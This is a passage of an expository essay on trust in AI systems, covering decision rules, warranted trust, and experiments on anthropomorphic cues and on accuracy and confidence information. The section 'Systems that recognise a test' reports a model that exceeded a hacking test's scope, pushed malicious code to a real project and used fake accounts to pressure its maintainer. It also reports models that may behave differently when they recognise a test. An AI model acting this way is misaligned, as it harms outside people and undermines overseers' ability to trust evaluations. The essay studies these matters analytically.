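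An average can also hide differences that users need to know about. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a program that does no better than a coin toss overall but makes its mistakes in a pattern. Users who learn the pattern can trust the program on the cases it tends to get right. Suppose the customs program is right on 99.5% of routine forms, which are four-fifths of the total, and 87% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 97%. The firm gains an average of 3.50 euros a form if the clerk checks everything, but 6.36 euros if it uses the program unchecked on routine forms and does the others by hand.

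Evidence that comes only from the seller is also weak because the seller can choose which results to publish. A program exactly at the upper threshold has about a 5% chance of a clean run of 215 trials. A seller who ran twenty such sets would have a 64% chance of getting at least one clean run, and could publish only that one. Saariluoma and colleagues call for independent information in the sentence just before their claim about more data, so a fair reading of the claim includes that condition.

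Sellers can also influence what buyers see as gains and losses. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how recruiters for network marketing schemes used stories to present the downside of recruiting friends and family as a benefit. Joining then looked rational even to someone who applied Coleman's rule correctly.

### Systems that recognise a test

It is no longer safe to assume that the most capable AI models work the same way in a trial as in use, as a bicycle does. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the internet. It went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*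 (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that the attempt did no real-world harm.

The Institute published its study of the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, in October 2026. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models simulated hacking challenges built from 100 scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. Among the newer Claude models, the rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

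Judged by the trial results, this is a large improvement. But the newer Claude models' written reasoning also mentioned far more often that they might be in a test of alignment, meaning whether a model keeps to what its operators intend. Mythos 5's reasoning raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore could not be confident that better alignment explained the fall in attacks, since the newer models may have held back because they recognised the test. Anthropic and the Institute disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

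Suppose a system detects nine in ten tests, behaves well in those, and never mistakes real use for a test. About 2,150 trials without a failure then provide only as much evidence as 215 such trials of a system that can't detect tests. If the system detects every test, no number of trials can show that it will behave well in real use.

Recognising a simulation can also make a system look worse than it is, because an attack on an invented target may seem to have no victim. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were made up. It might behave better, or at least differently, with real targets. GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, never delivered any code, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might deliver it where attacking is easier.

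Mythos 5's answers to questions did not reliably predict its actions. In replays of the original incident, the researchers gave it an edited summary of its work so far and then, in separate runs, either questioned it or had it resume the task. When questioned, it often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When it resumed the task from the same kind of summary, it still attacked. These results all come from hacking challenges, and Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence about other kinds of work. Test recognition is a wider problem, though. Anthropic found that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that test results are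 a weaker basis for policy than many current frameworks assume.

### Warranted and unwarranted trust

Jacovi and colleagues call trust in a system "warranted" if the system's trustworthiness causes it and "unwarranted" if something else does. Trust is warranted if it would fall if the system were made worse. If two buyers trust the same good program equally, one because of its test record and the other because it looks expensive, only the first buyer's trust is warranted.

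In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a large budget tends to pay for both a good model and a polished interface, so polish and quality often go together. But a user who trusts the program because of its polish would still trust it if somebody replaced the model with a bad one. That trust is unwarranted, even if the program is good and never fails the user. Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, and then measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

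Warranted trust and calibrated trust overlap but are not the same. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) suggests that warranted trust will usually be appropriate, but that appropriate trust may be unwarranted, as when a user trusts a good program because they like its polish. Trust can also be warranted but inappropriate, as when an operator's trust rises and falls with a machine's performance but is always a little too high.

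Warranted trust also differs from rational trust. An experienced machinist's trust in a lathe is warranted but intuitive if she grows uneasy as soon as it starts to run badly but can't say why. A buyer who trusts a program because of a forged certificate has a reason that can be stated and tested, so the trust is rational until someone exposes the forgery. It is still unwarranted, because it would continue however much the program got worse. Trust based on tests that a system recognises is also rational but unwarranted if the system could get worse in real use and still pass them.

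Jacovi and colleagues describe trust based on a system's behaviour as, in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme. They also describe another source of warranted trust, the system's reasoning, which helps users who can follow it and know what sound reasoning on the subject looks like. Järviniemi and colleagues used this source when they read the models' written reasoning, which they call crucial to understanding the incident. They also point out that the models under investigation produced this reasoning and that it is unclear how to verify it.

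### Trust without belief

So far, rational trust has meant trust that follows evidence about whether the machine will work. In *The cognitive attitude of rational trust*, Frost-Arnold (2014) argues that it can also be rational to trust someone to do something without believing that they will do it. On this account, trusting them means using "they will do it" as a premise in one's plans, whether one believes the premise or merely accepts it.

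The distinction between belief and acceptance comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Three people thinking of building a house together might agree to assume that every contractor will charge the top of the estimate. None of them has to believe it, and they would use other figures if betting on the final price. People can choose to accept something for a practical purpose in one setting only, but they cannot normally choose their beliefs, which depend mainly on evidence and stay the same across settings.

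In one of Frost-Arnold's examples, a patient facing a minor procedure has doubts about the doctor. Looking into the doctor's record would take time and cause needless anxiety, so the patient decides to trust the doctor and plans the recovery on that basis. Frost-Arnold calls this "coping trust". Frost-Arnold also discusses a shopkeeper who trusts a convicted thief with the till in the hope of reforming him, and people who trust a speaker more than they feel inclined to because they suspect themselves of prejudice. Coping trust carries over to machines most easily, since a machine will not reform because someone trusts it. A person who knows they overreact to machines' mistakes could correct for that too, but for accuracy, not to avoid wronging the machine. Frost-Arnold says the account also covers reliance, so it applies to machines even if Ryan is right that nobody can trust them.

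Saariluoma and colleagues cite this article when they define rational trust as trust based on justifiable or provable reasons. The citation is a little odd, because much of the article defends trusting people without evidence that they will perform. But the patient has a reason that can be stated and tested: the risk is small, and finding out more would take more effort than it is worth. Similarly, someone who needs a single customs form would be foolish to run 215 trials first. They should still check that form, because coping trust doesn't raise p.

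Frost-Arnold argues that when an error would have serious consequences, a person may have good reason to set aside even a belief that the other party will perform. On this account, overwhelming evidence against a claim also rules out accepting it, so nobody can accept that a known con artist will look after their savings.

Pamela Hieronymi objects that trust without belief is a lesser sort of trust. If a friend waits for you at a restaurant while doubting that you will come, you may feel the friend did not trust you. Frost-Arnold answers that you could just as naturally thank the friend for trusting you anyway. The objection has less force for machines, because nobody owes a machine their confidence as they might owe it to a friend.

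Frost-Arnold's point about back-up plans is more important for oversight. A teacher who has invited a guest speaker may idly imagine the speaker forgetting and still trust her fully. But if the teacher packs a film just in case, that is an attempt to be less vulnerable, and Frost-Arnold takes it as a sign of distrust, or of a mixture of trust and distrust. By this standard, a firm that uses the customs program with checks has a mixed attitude towards it, which is the rational attitude between 0.90 and 0.986.

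### What the models leave out

The firm in the example knows what an error costs, but in practice the loss is often the least certain figure, and the answer is very sensitive to it. If an undetected error cost 4,000 euros instead of 400, the program would be worth using with checks only if its probability of being right were above about 0.988, and without checks only above about 0.9986. Showing that it met the second threshold would take more than 2,100 error-free trials. A program that is right 95% of the time, which was worth using with checks at the lower loss, would no longer be worth using at all. Nobody can settle L in advance for a general-purpose model that drafts both birthday cards and contracts. The formal models also use averages, which are a poor guide for a firm that a single bad error could bankrupt.

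Coleman's L is the loss to the person who decides, but other people may bear most of the harm. Suppose only 40 of the 400 euros fall on the firm, and customers whose goods are stuck at the border bear the rest. Counting only its own loss, the firm should stop checking once p passes about 0.86. At p = 0.90 it would gain 5 euros a form, while the firm and its customers together would lose 31. Jacovi and colleagues note a similar split in credit scoring, where the loan officer risks a default and the applicant risks a refusal or a higher interest rate. The software maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted had no part in the decision to run the test. The person deciding can include everyone's losses in L, but the rule does not require it.

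Finally, few users run their own trials; they hear from an expert, an inspector or a colleague that somebody else did. Coleman had already examined simple three-party systems of trust in an essay of 1981–82. Jacovi and colleagues count expert opinion as one source of evidence about a machine, but treat whether the expert deserves trust as a question of trust between people. Doubt about the expert limits how much confidence a report can justify. Suppose the customs program is reported to be 99.5% accurate, but there is one chance in ten that the report is worthless and the true figure is 90%. The firm should then use an overall p of 0.9855, which is just low enough to make checking worthwhile again. Basing the same report on more trials would hardly help.

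Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, looks at longer chains, in which AI agents supervise other agents and a person sits at the top. People and agents at every step have to take an approval from below on trust, but any of them who are competent can examine a reason. Lumbroso calls a reason legible if another person can read it, contestable if it comes with a statement of what would overturn it, and verifiable if someone can check it against what the system does. When AI systems built a mobile app for him, he could verify that it did what he wanted. He could read and challenge the reasons for its technical choices, but only someone else could have verified them. He offers this as an illustration, not as proof that the method works.

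Most people who depend on a machine are in Lumbroso's position, or a worse one. A certificate marked only "passed" gives them nothing to question. If it also lists the number of trials, the kinds of cases tested, and the result that would have counted as a failure, at least some readers can find out whether it is wrong.

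## Experiments on crediting machines with human qualities

Most people who use a machine never see a test certificate, but they notice its name, its voice and how others describe it. Researchers call such features anthropomorphic cues when they encourage people to see the machine as human-like. Ryan and others think it is a mistake to credit a machine with goodwill. Experiments can show whether people do so, and whether they then depend on the machine more.

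### Early studies of computers and cars

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed that people treat computers as social actors. According to Everett and colleagues, this line of work found that people apply social rules and expectations to machines and perceive personalities in them. People can behave this way without believing that the machine is a person, as when someone thanks a cash machine out of habit.

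Waytz, Heafner and Epley extended the idea to trust in a 2014 driving simulator study. People trusted a self-driving car more when it had human-like features such as a name, a gender and a voice. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) cites this result with similar ones from later studies of vehicles, and points out that the cues were unrelated to what the vehicles could do. A pleasant voice isn't evidence that a car drives safely, so trust based on it is unwarranted in the sense of Jacovi and colleagues.

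Human-like cues may also affect how people respond to a machine's mistakes. In a 2016 study that Colombatto and colleagues cite, de Visser and colleagues found that people who saw an automated agent make errors were more reluctant to revise their trust in it if it was human-like.

These studies do not show what the cues changed in people's minds. When psychologists ask people to rate the mental abilities of different beings, the answers tend to fall into two groups, one covering reasoning and planning and the other covering sensations and emotions. A talking car might seem cleverer, more capable of feeling, or both, and any of these could explain why people trusted it more.

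### Consciousness, intelligence and advice

Colombatto and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities. They recruited adults in the United States online in July and August 2024, matching the sample to the population by age and gender, and analysed data from 410 people. In one task, participants answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, they saw another answer that the researchers attributed to ChatGPT, and they could then change their own. In the other task, they rated from 1 to 100 the extent to which ChatGPT has conscious experiences and how capable it is of 20 other mental states. The two tasks came in random order.

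About 43% of participants gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating for consciousness. The other 57% allowed some possibility of it, but the median rating was only 6. The average rating was 59 for mental states to do with intelligence, such as memory and planning, and 12 for states to do with experience, such as happiness and fear. So most participants thought ChatGPT was fairly intelligent but felt little or nothing.

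Participants disagreed with the advice on 39% of the questions and switched to it in 58% of those cases. The researchers compared how conscious each person thought ChatGPT was with how often that person switched and how they answered two questions about trust. They measured each relationship as a correlation, where 1 means that two measures rise together along a straight line and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

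| Measure | Correlation with rating ChatGPT as conscious |
|---|---|
| Stated trust in ChatGPT's advice in general | 0.25 |
| Stated trust in its advice on this task | 0.11 |
| Taking its advice | −0.10 |

The relationship gets weaker as the measure gets closer to an actual decision. Even the largest correlation is modest, accounting for only about 6% of the variation in general trust. The evidence for the small negative correlation with taking advice was inconclusive, but there was strong evidence against a positive one. The data were roughly fifty times as likely if there was no correlation as if there was a positive one.

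Ratings of intelligence, by contrast, strongly predicted who took the advice. Among people who credited ChatGPT with almost no experience, those who rated its intelligence ten points higher switched about three percentage points more often. People who gave it higher ratings for experience switched somewhat less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional AI to be volatile or biased, though they did not test this explanation.

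The study is correlational, so it cannot show that seeing ChatGPT as intelligent made anyone take its advice. People who like new technology might both rate it as intelligent and follow it. Following the advice could also have led people to rate ChatGPT as more intelligent, but participants gave similar intelligence ratings whether they did the advice task first or second. A more basic problem is that the intelligence ratings included "knowing" and "memory". In a quiz about facts, asking whether ChatGPT knows things is close to asking whether its answers are right. The result may therefore show mainly that performance trust predicts reliance, as one would expect.

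The advice attributed to ChatGPT actually came from people who had answered the same kind of questions earlier, which let the researchers control its format and accuracy. It was right 62.5% of the time, and participants' own first answers were right 62.7% of the time. Each question had only two possible answers, so whenever a participant and the advice disagreed, exactly one of them was right, and each was about equally likely to be the right one. Switching therefore barely improved participants' accuracy, and their final answers were right 63.1% of the time.

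It would be unfair to call all this switching overreliance. ChatGPT probably knows more about the populations of countries than the average person does, so switching was reasonable for participants who believed the researchers. Their trust, much like that of the buyer with the forged certificate, was rational but unwarranted. Participants who happened to get more accurate advice were no more likely to take it, which again suggests that they relied on their beliefs about ChatGPT rather than on the quality of its answers.

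### What people say and what they do

Stated trust was related to what participants did. Those who said they trusted the advice on the task took more of it, with a correlation of 0.58. The correlation between taking advice and stated trust in general was lower, at 0.41. But participants answered the trust questions at the end, so some may have judged their trust partly by remembering what they had just done.

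The part of stated trust that goes with seeing ChatGPT as conscious seems unrelated to behaviour. This may be because a question about trust "in general" partly measures how warmly people feel towards ChatGPT, and warmth has little bearing on factual questions such as whether Colombia has more people than Germany. Colombatto and colleagues acknowledge that emotion might matter more for advice about relationships or mental health. They also cite earlier work by Kulms and Kopp, who found that a human-like appearance affected people's reported trust more than their behaviour, which depended more on the accuracy of the advice.

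People's stated trust in a machine can also understate its influence on them. Everett and colleagues describe a study across several cultures in which people said they trusted AI advisers on moral questions less than human ones, but revised their judgments by similar amounts after advice from either.

Colombatto and colleagues found that the more often people used companion apps such as Replika, the more consciousness they credited to ChatGPT and the less of its advice they took. How often people used chatbots like ChatGPT predicted neither. The researchers cannot tell whether companion apps change people's beliefs or attract people who already hold them.

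### From intelligence to good character

None of this directly tests whether people credit machines with honesty or goodwill. Someone could rate ChatGPT as conscious without placing any moral trust in it, since a conscious being can lie. Myers and Everett come closer to testing this in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, where they examined whether people who think a machine is intelligent infer that it is also moral, using nine studies with 3,895 participants in total.

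In one pilot study, 331 people read an optimistic or a pessimistic expert account of how intelligent AI would become. Those who read the optimistic account expected future AI to be more moral and more trustworthy, but also more dangerous. In two later pilots, with 362 and 332 people, participants rated an AI comparable to current models, then read about a breakthrough that greatly increased either its intelligence or its morality. After reading that it had become more intelligent, people also rated it as more moral. This is better evidence that people infer morality from intelligence than a simple correlation would be, because they had been told only about the increase in intelligence.

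Overall, a breakthrough in intelligence made the AI seem more dangerous, while a breakthrough in morality made it seem more trustworthy. So people may infer some good character from intelligence and still see a very intelligent machine as a threat.

Inferring morality from intelligence may be a mistake. Some AI safety researchers defend the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goals. Myers and Everett accept that, among models now in use, the more capable ones tend to agree better with human moral judgments, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, not intelligence. Someone who makes the inference may then be right for the wrong reason, and would still trust an equally intelligent model whose makers had skipped the training. The highly capable Mythos 5 carried out attacks in the UK institute's tests, which shows that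 the inference can fail badly.

### Changing the words people hear

Several experiments have varied how a machine is presented and randomly assigned people to the versions. Random assignment rules out, for instance, enthusiasts having chosen the friendlier description.

Ryan wanted people to say "reliable AI" because "trustworthy AI" might lead them to expect goodwill. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2025) tested the two phrases on 478 people recruited online. Each participant read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, judged three stories about AI that assists drivers, and said how far they agreed with eight statements about the technology.

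The label did not change how much participants blamed the AI or held it accountable, or how confident they felt about driving with it. People in the "trustworthy" group agreed more with two of the eight statements, that the AI would be easy to learn to use and that such systems "care about our well-being". They did not see the AI as more competent and were no more inclined to use it.

Neither difference is solid evidence for Ryan's worry. The result for ease of learning only just reached statistical significance, which is weak evidence when researchers test eight statements. The result for well-being was much stronger, but Dorsch and Deroy admit that they may have caused it. They had told the "trustworthy" group that such AI should care about ethical norms, so participants could have been repeating what they had just read. Still, the group that saw the AI as more caring was no keener to use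 it. Dorsch and Deroy conclude that policymakers and companies would lose nothing by talking about reliability instead.

*From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment comparing whole product descriptions. The researchers invented eight pairs of products, such as two online health services, and wrote a human-like and a plain description of each product. The human-like descriptions portrayed a product as something that thinks, acts on its own, communicates or has a brain-like structure. Each of the 954 participants chose between the two products in a pair, one described in human-like terms and the other plainly. Some said which they would trust more for their own use, some said which would give its users better results, and some answered both questions.

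When participants chose for themselves, they picked the product with the human-like description 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51% of the time. The figure for users in general was also 51%, and neither differs significantly from an even split. Over the two rounds of the study, human-like descriptions did better for personal assistants and recommendation systems. A legal program called Judy did better with a plain description, while its rival JurisDecide did better with a human-like one. But with so many comparisons, a few such differences will turn up by chance, and some of those in the first round did not recur in the second, after the researchers changed which kind of human-like language each product got.

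The participants' comments show that plain language can also mislead. One person was ready to trust an email assistant with personal data "more than any AI" after reading that it used automatic pattern matching, which was the researchers' plain term for AI. Another preferred a legal program because its description did not mention neural networks. Both could give a reason for their trust, but the reasons were false.

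Many participants also said they distrusted both products and had chosen the one that seemed less bad. A forced choice shows which product people prefer, but not how much they trust either. A human-like description could in principle raise or lower people's trust in both products without changing which one they choose.

### Videos about machines, tools and companions

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured both trust and reliance. In November 2024, the researchers assigned 470 American adults without a computing background to one of four groups. Three groups each watched a different video, under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions. The fourth group watched no video. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how the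 models learn from data.

Participants then rated language models on 40 mental capacities, from 1 to 7. People who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. They gave higher ratings for cognitive and emotional abilities, but not for bodily states such as feeling tired. The difference remained when the researchers left out the capacities the video had mentioned, so the participants had not simply repeated its claims.

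People who had watched the companion video reported less trust in what language models produce than people who had watched the tool video, with averages of 4.31 and 4.77 out of 7. The other two groups came in between. If crediting a machine with a mind made people trust it, the companion group should have reported the most trust. The results do not show clearly whether the tool video raised trust, the companion video lowered it, or both. They still fit the findings of Colombatto and colleagues, since in both studies people trusted or followed a model more readily for its abilities than for any feelings it might have.

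A source does not have to seem human for people to believe it. Euro Security's *When machines seem more credible than humans* (2026) describes research at the University of Waterloo and University College London in which people rated answers from AI systems as more credible than identical answers from humans.

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", an invented language model. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For example, one answer said it was possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and then that scuba diving there was banned.

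The companion video again led people to credit language models with more mental capacities, but it did not lead them to rely more on Theta. People in the companion group gave the same answer as Theta 77% of the time, compared with 74% to 76% in the other groups, a difference that was not significant. Across groups, people agreed with Theta 85% of the time when its answers were consistent and 62% of the time when it contradicted itself. The drop was larger in the group that had watched the machine video, from 87% to 57%.

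A contradiction is a good reason to doubt an answer, and any reader can spot one without knowing the subject. The machine video may therefore have moved people a little towards rational trust. It probably did little to help them find the right answer, because half of Theta's inconsistent answers gave the correct conclusion. Participants were generally poor at recognising errors. They agreed with 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

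### Why "I trust the AI" sounds natural

*Trust in AI is not a conceptual confusion* (Landes, Claessens and Everett, 2026) examines how people talk about trust. Participants said that "I trust the AI" makes sense and sounds natural, but that "I trust the moon" and "I trust the number five" do not. They also thought that AI is the kind of thing that can have good intentions.

This is evidence against one version of the philosophical objection, that trusting a machine is a category mistake any competent speaker could notice. If it were, "I trust the AI" should sound about as odd as "I trust the number five". Anyone who still calls it a mistake has to say that ordinary speakers misunderstand AI or trust.

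In Colombatto's survey, 57% of participants allowed that ChatGPT might be conscious. This shows what people believe about machines, but it is not evidence that the beliefs are true. Crediting machines with human qualities may well feel natural, but so does saying that the sun rises, which describes how the sky looks from the ground and not how the sun moves. To find out whether machines have intentions or goodwill, one has to study the machines and decide what those qualities would require.

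It is also unclear what people mean by the sentence. They may mean only that the AI usually works, as a climber might say of a trusted rope, or they may mean that the company behind it is honest. Ryan could accept both. The finding about good intentions is harder for Ryan to dismiss, because it suggests that at least some people mean more than reliability. Viehoff asks which concept of trust people ought to use, and a study of how they already speak can inform that choice but not settle it.

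### Trust, reliance, both or neither?

The recent experiments give little support to the idea that people rely more on a machine because it seems human.

| Study | What varied | Stated trust | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and colleagues | How conscious people thought ChatGPT was | Higher in general | No higher |
| Dorsch and Deroy | "Trustworthy" or "reliable" AI | More belief that the AI cares, no more that it is competent | Not measured, but intention to use was unchanged |
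| Inie and colleagues | Human-like or plain descriptions | No overall difference | Not measured |
| Chen and colleagues | Companion video or another presentation | Lower than after the tool video | No overall difference |

The older results on cars need not conflict with these. Waytz and colleagues studied a car that had a voice, while most of the recent work changed only what people read or watched beforehand. A passenger hears the voice throughout the drive but can easily forget a description. A physical body might matter even more. Inie and colleagues mention an experiment in which children aged seven to nine tended to repeat the wrong answers that a group of robots gave unanimously to a simple visual task. This shows that robots can influence behaviour, but does not on its own show that a human-like robot has more influence than a plain one.

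The most plausible reading is that human-like cues can raise stated trust but have little or no effect on reliance in factual tasks, and that beliefs about ability matter more for both trust and reliance. A cue could still affect reliance indirectly if it made a machine seem more intelligent. Chen's companion video did raise ratings of cognitive ability (5.00, compared with 4.47 in the other groups), but it did not lead people to rely more on Theta.

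The evidence for "no effect" is stronger in some studies than in others. For Inie's choices about personal trust, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points either way, assuming the choices are independent. A large average preference for human-like descriptions is therefore very unlikely, at least for products like these. Chen's estimates of reliance are less precise, with a margin of about five points for each group, so the researchers could have missed a real difference of two or three points. A difference of that size would hardly matter to one user answering a quiz question, but it could matter for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

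A single online session can show whether a message changes people's ratings a few minutes later, but it is much less informative about habits. Chen and colleagues found signs that such effects can shift quickly, even within a session. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had already worked through Theta's answers rated the cognitive abilities of language models at 5.4, compared with 5.8 for those who had not. Contact with a source that was often wrong seems to have weakened the message's effect. Months of contact with a system that is usually right could strengthen it, and months of friendly conversation might create an attachment that a short video cannot.

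Participants also lost nothing that mattered to them if they got Colombia's population wrong, so they had little reason to think hard about whom to believe. The results may not carry over to a patient deciding whether to take a chatbot's medical advice. They may also date quickly because the systems change and people get used to them, as Everett and colleagues warn about this field in general. Chen's participants became somewhat less willing between 2024 and 2025 to credit language models with cognitive abilities, even though the models had improved.

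Measuring average reliance can also miss the effect that matters most for safety. Suppose people follow a friendly system and a plain one equally often while both work well. If both then get worse, and people stop following the plain one but keep following the friendly one, the friendly manner has made their trust less warranted even though it didn't raise their reliance at the start. The 2016 finding by de Visser and colleagues points to this danger. To test for it in current systems, researchers would have to vary both how human-like a system seems and how well it works, then track people's decisions over weeks of use.

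## Experiments on giving people reasons to trust or doubt

Accuracy figures, confidence scores and sources can be evidence of how well a machine works, unlike its name or voice. In many experiments, researchers have given people such information along with a machine's advice. If people base their trust on evidence, they should then accept more of the right advice, less of the wrong advice, or both.

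### How researchers score reliance

Suppose two people each make 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice from an AI system that is right 80 times.

| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, out of 80 | 76 | 70 |
| Wrong answers followed, out of 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Underreliance (share of right answers rejected) | 5% | 12.5% |
| Overreliance (share of wrong answers followed) | 75% | 25% |
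| Answers followed in total | 91 | 75 |
| Correct decisions | 81 | 85 |

The second user agrees with the AI less often but makes more correct decisions. The questions are yes-or-no, so a user who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. The second user gets 85 decisions right, 70 by accepting correct answers and 15 by rejecting wrong ones. The first gets 81 right, 76 by accepting and 5 by rejecting. Accepting every answer would have produced 80 correct decisions, so the first user's own judgment added one.

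A more accurate AI would reverse the order. If it were right 95 times in 100 and both users kept the same habits, the first would get about 91.5 of 100 decisions right on average and the second about 87. The first user does better whenever the AI's accuracy is above about 87%, but following every answer would then beat them both. These scores treat the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. When one is worse, the user also has to weigh how much worse, as the firm did with its customs forms.

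People may agree with advice without relying on it, because they would have given the same answer anyway. In stricter experiments, people therefore answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three signs of excessive reliance: people accept advice more often than the system is right, they accept wrong advice more often than right advice, or they are more likely to abandon a right answer after wrong advice than to correct a wrong answer after right advice. The first user above shows the first sign, having accepted 91 answers when the system was right 80 times. But this sign can mislead, because someone who knows nothing about the subject and sensibly accepts everything would show it too.

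The same group of people can also rely on a system both too little and too much. In one task in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users had an underreliance rate of 42% and an overreliance rate of 37%. Raising or lowering the whole group's trust would reduce one problem and make the other worse.

### Stating how accurate the system is

The simplest evidence to offer is the system's overall record. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin, in which people's trust depended much more on the system's stated and observed accuracy than on the confidence score for each prediction. That seems sensible, since a track record is usually better evidence than a system's own confidence score.

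People do not always make good use of an AI's track record. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Participants answered 37.0% of the questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. If the AI was as accurate on these questions as it had been before, they would have done far better by copying every answer. Every group received the accuracy figure, so the experiment cannot show what effect it had.

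Participants' self-confidence was part of the problem, as each extra point of confidence in their first answer went with 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting answer from the AI. People have to compare an accuracy figure with their own accuracy to use it rationally, and they rarely know their own. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju of 249 people, in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject advice they should have taken.

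### Showing confidence in each answer

Unlike an overall accuracy figure, a confidence score can show users which answers to doubt, if it is higher when the system is right. But AI systems are often overconfident. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct for this.

The 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw which colour an AI had picked as the most numerous, along with its confidence score, and judged whether it was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and after each of the 50 rounds participants found out whether they had judged it correctly.

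| The AI's confidence scores | Correct judgments, first 10 rounds | Correct judgments, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people who used the overconfident AI were doing as well as those who used the standard one. They had, in effect, learned to believe it only when its stated confidence was above about 75%.

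Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple model. Let c be the AI's stated confidence and v the chance that a person gives it of being right. Then

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w · log(c/(1 − c))

Here b is the person's baseline trust and w is how much the AI's confidence score influences them. After each round, both numbers change in proportion to how far the outcome differed from what the person expected. At the start, when the AI reported 50% confidence, the average participant expected it to be right about 65% of the time.

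Someone facing the reversed scores needs a negative w. Those who learned this pattern reached about −2.15, but the 44% of the group who failed to learn it ended with an average w close to zero. They had stopped paying attention to the score but had not worked out that they should read it backwards.

This is good evidence that people can match their trust to a system's record, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Participants got feedback at once, whereas a person who asks a chatbot about a contract may not find out for years whether the answer was right. The scores also separated right from wrong answers so well that someone who interpreted them perfectly would have been correct 97% of the time.

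Results from other tasks are mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025), which compared several interface aids, found that showing the AI's confidence reduced reliance on wrong advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched answers, and the quality of the explanation mattered more. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* reports a 2020 experiment in which confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but did not by themselves improve joint decisions. One possible reason is that a low score gives people reason to doubt an answer without giving them a better one. If users find the same questions hard as the AI does, their doubt is justified but does not help them find the right answer.

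### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran an experiment on explanations. They asked 308 American adults eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from Theta, an invented language model that Chen and colleagues also used. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

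The last two columns below combine the results into an overall score, first for Theta as it was and then for a system that is right 90% of the time. The second calculation assumes people would treat the better system's answers the same way they treated Theta's, which nobody has tested here.

| What came with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | User accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | User accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time |
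|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues do not report that difference as significant. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a reason to trust or doubt should. By this calculation, sources alone are best for a system that is right less than about 57% of the time, and sources with an explanation are better above that.

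Participants followed bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers kept only questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. The low scores in the table are therefore a poor guide to how well people do with everyday questions.

The sources were also better than many that chatbots provide. All of them were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When people opened a source for a wrong answer, they ended up correct 37% of the time, compared with 24% when sources were available but left unopened. Most people still followed the wrong answer after opening a source. The people who clicked may also have been more careful, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Those who clicked spent an average of 2.1 minutes on each question,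 compared with 1.1 minutes for those who didn't.

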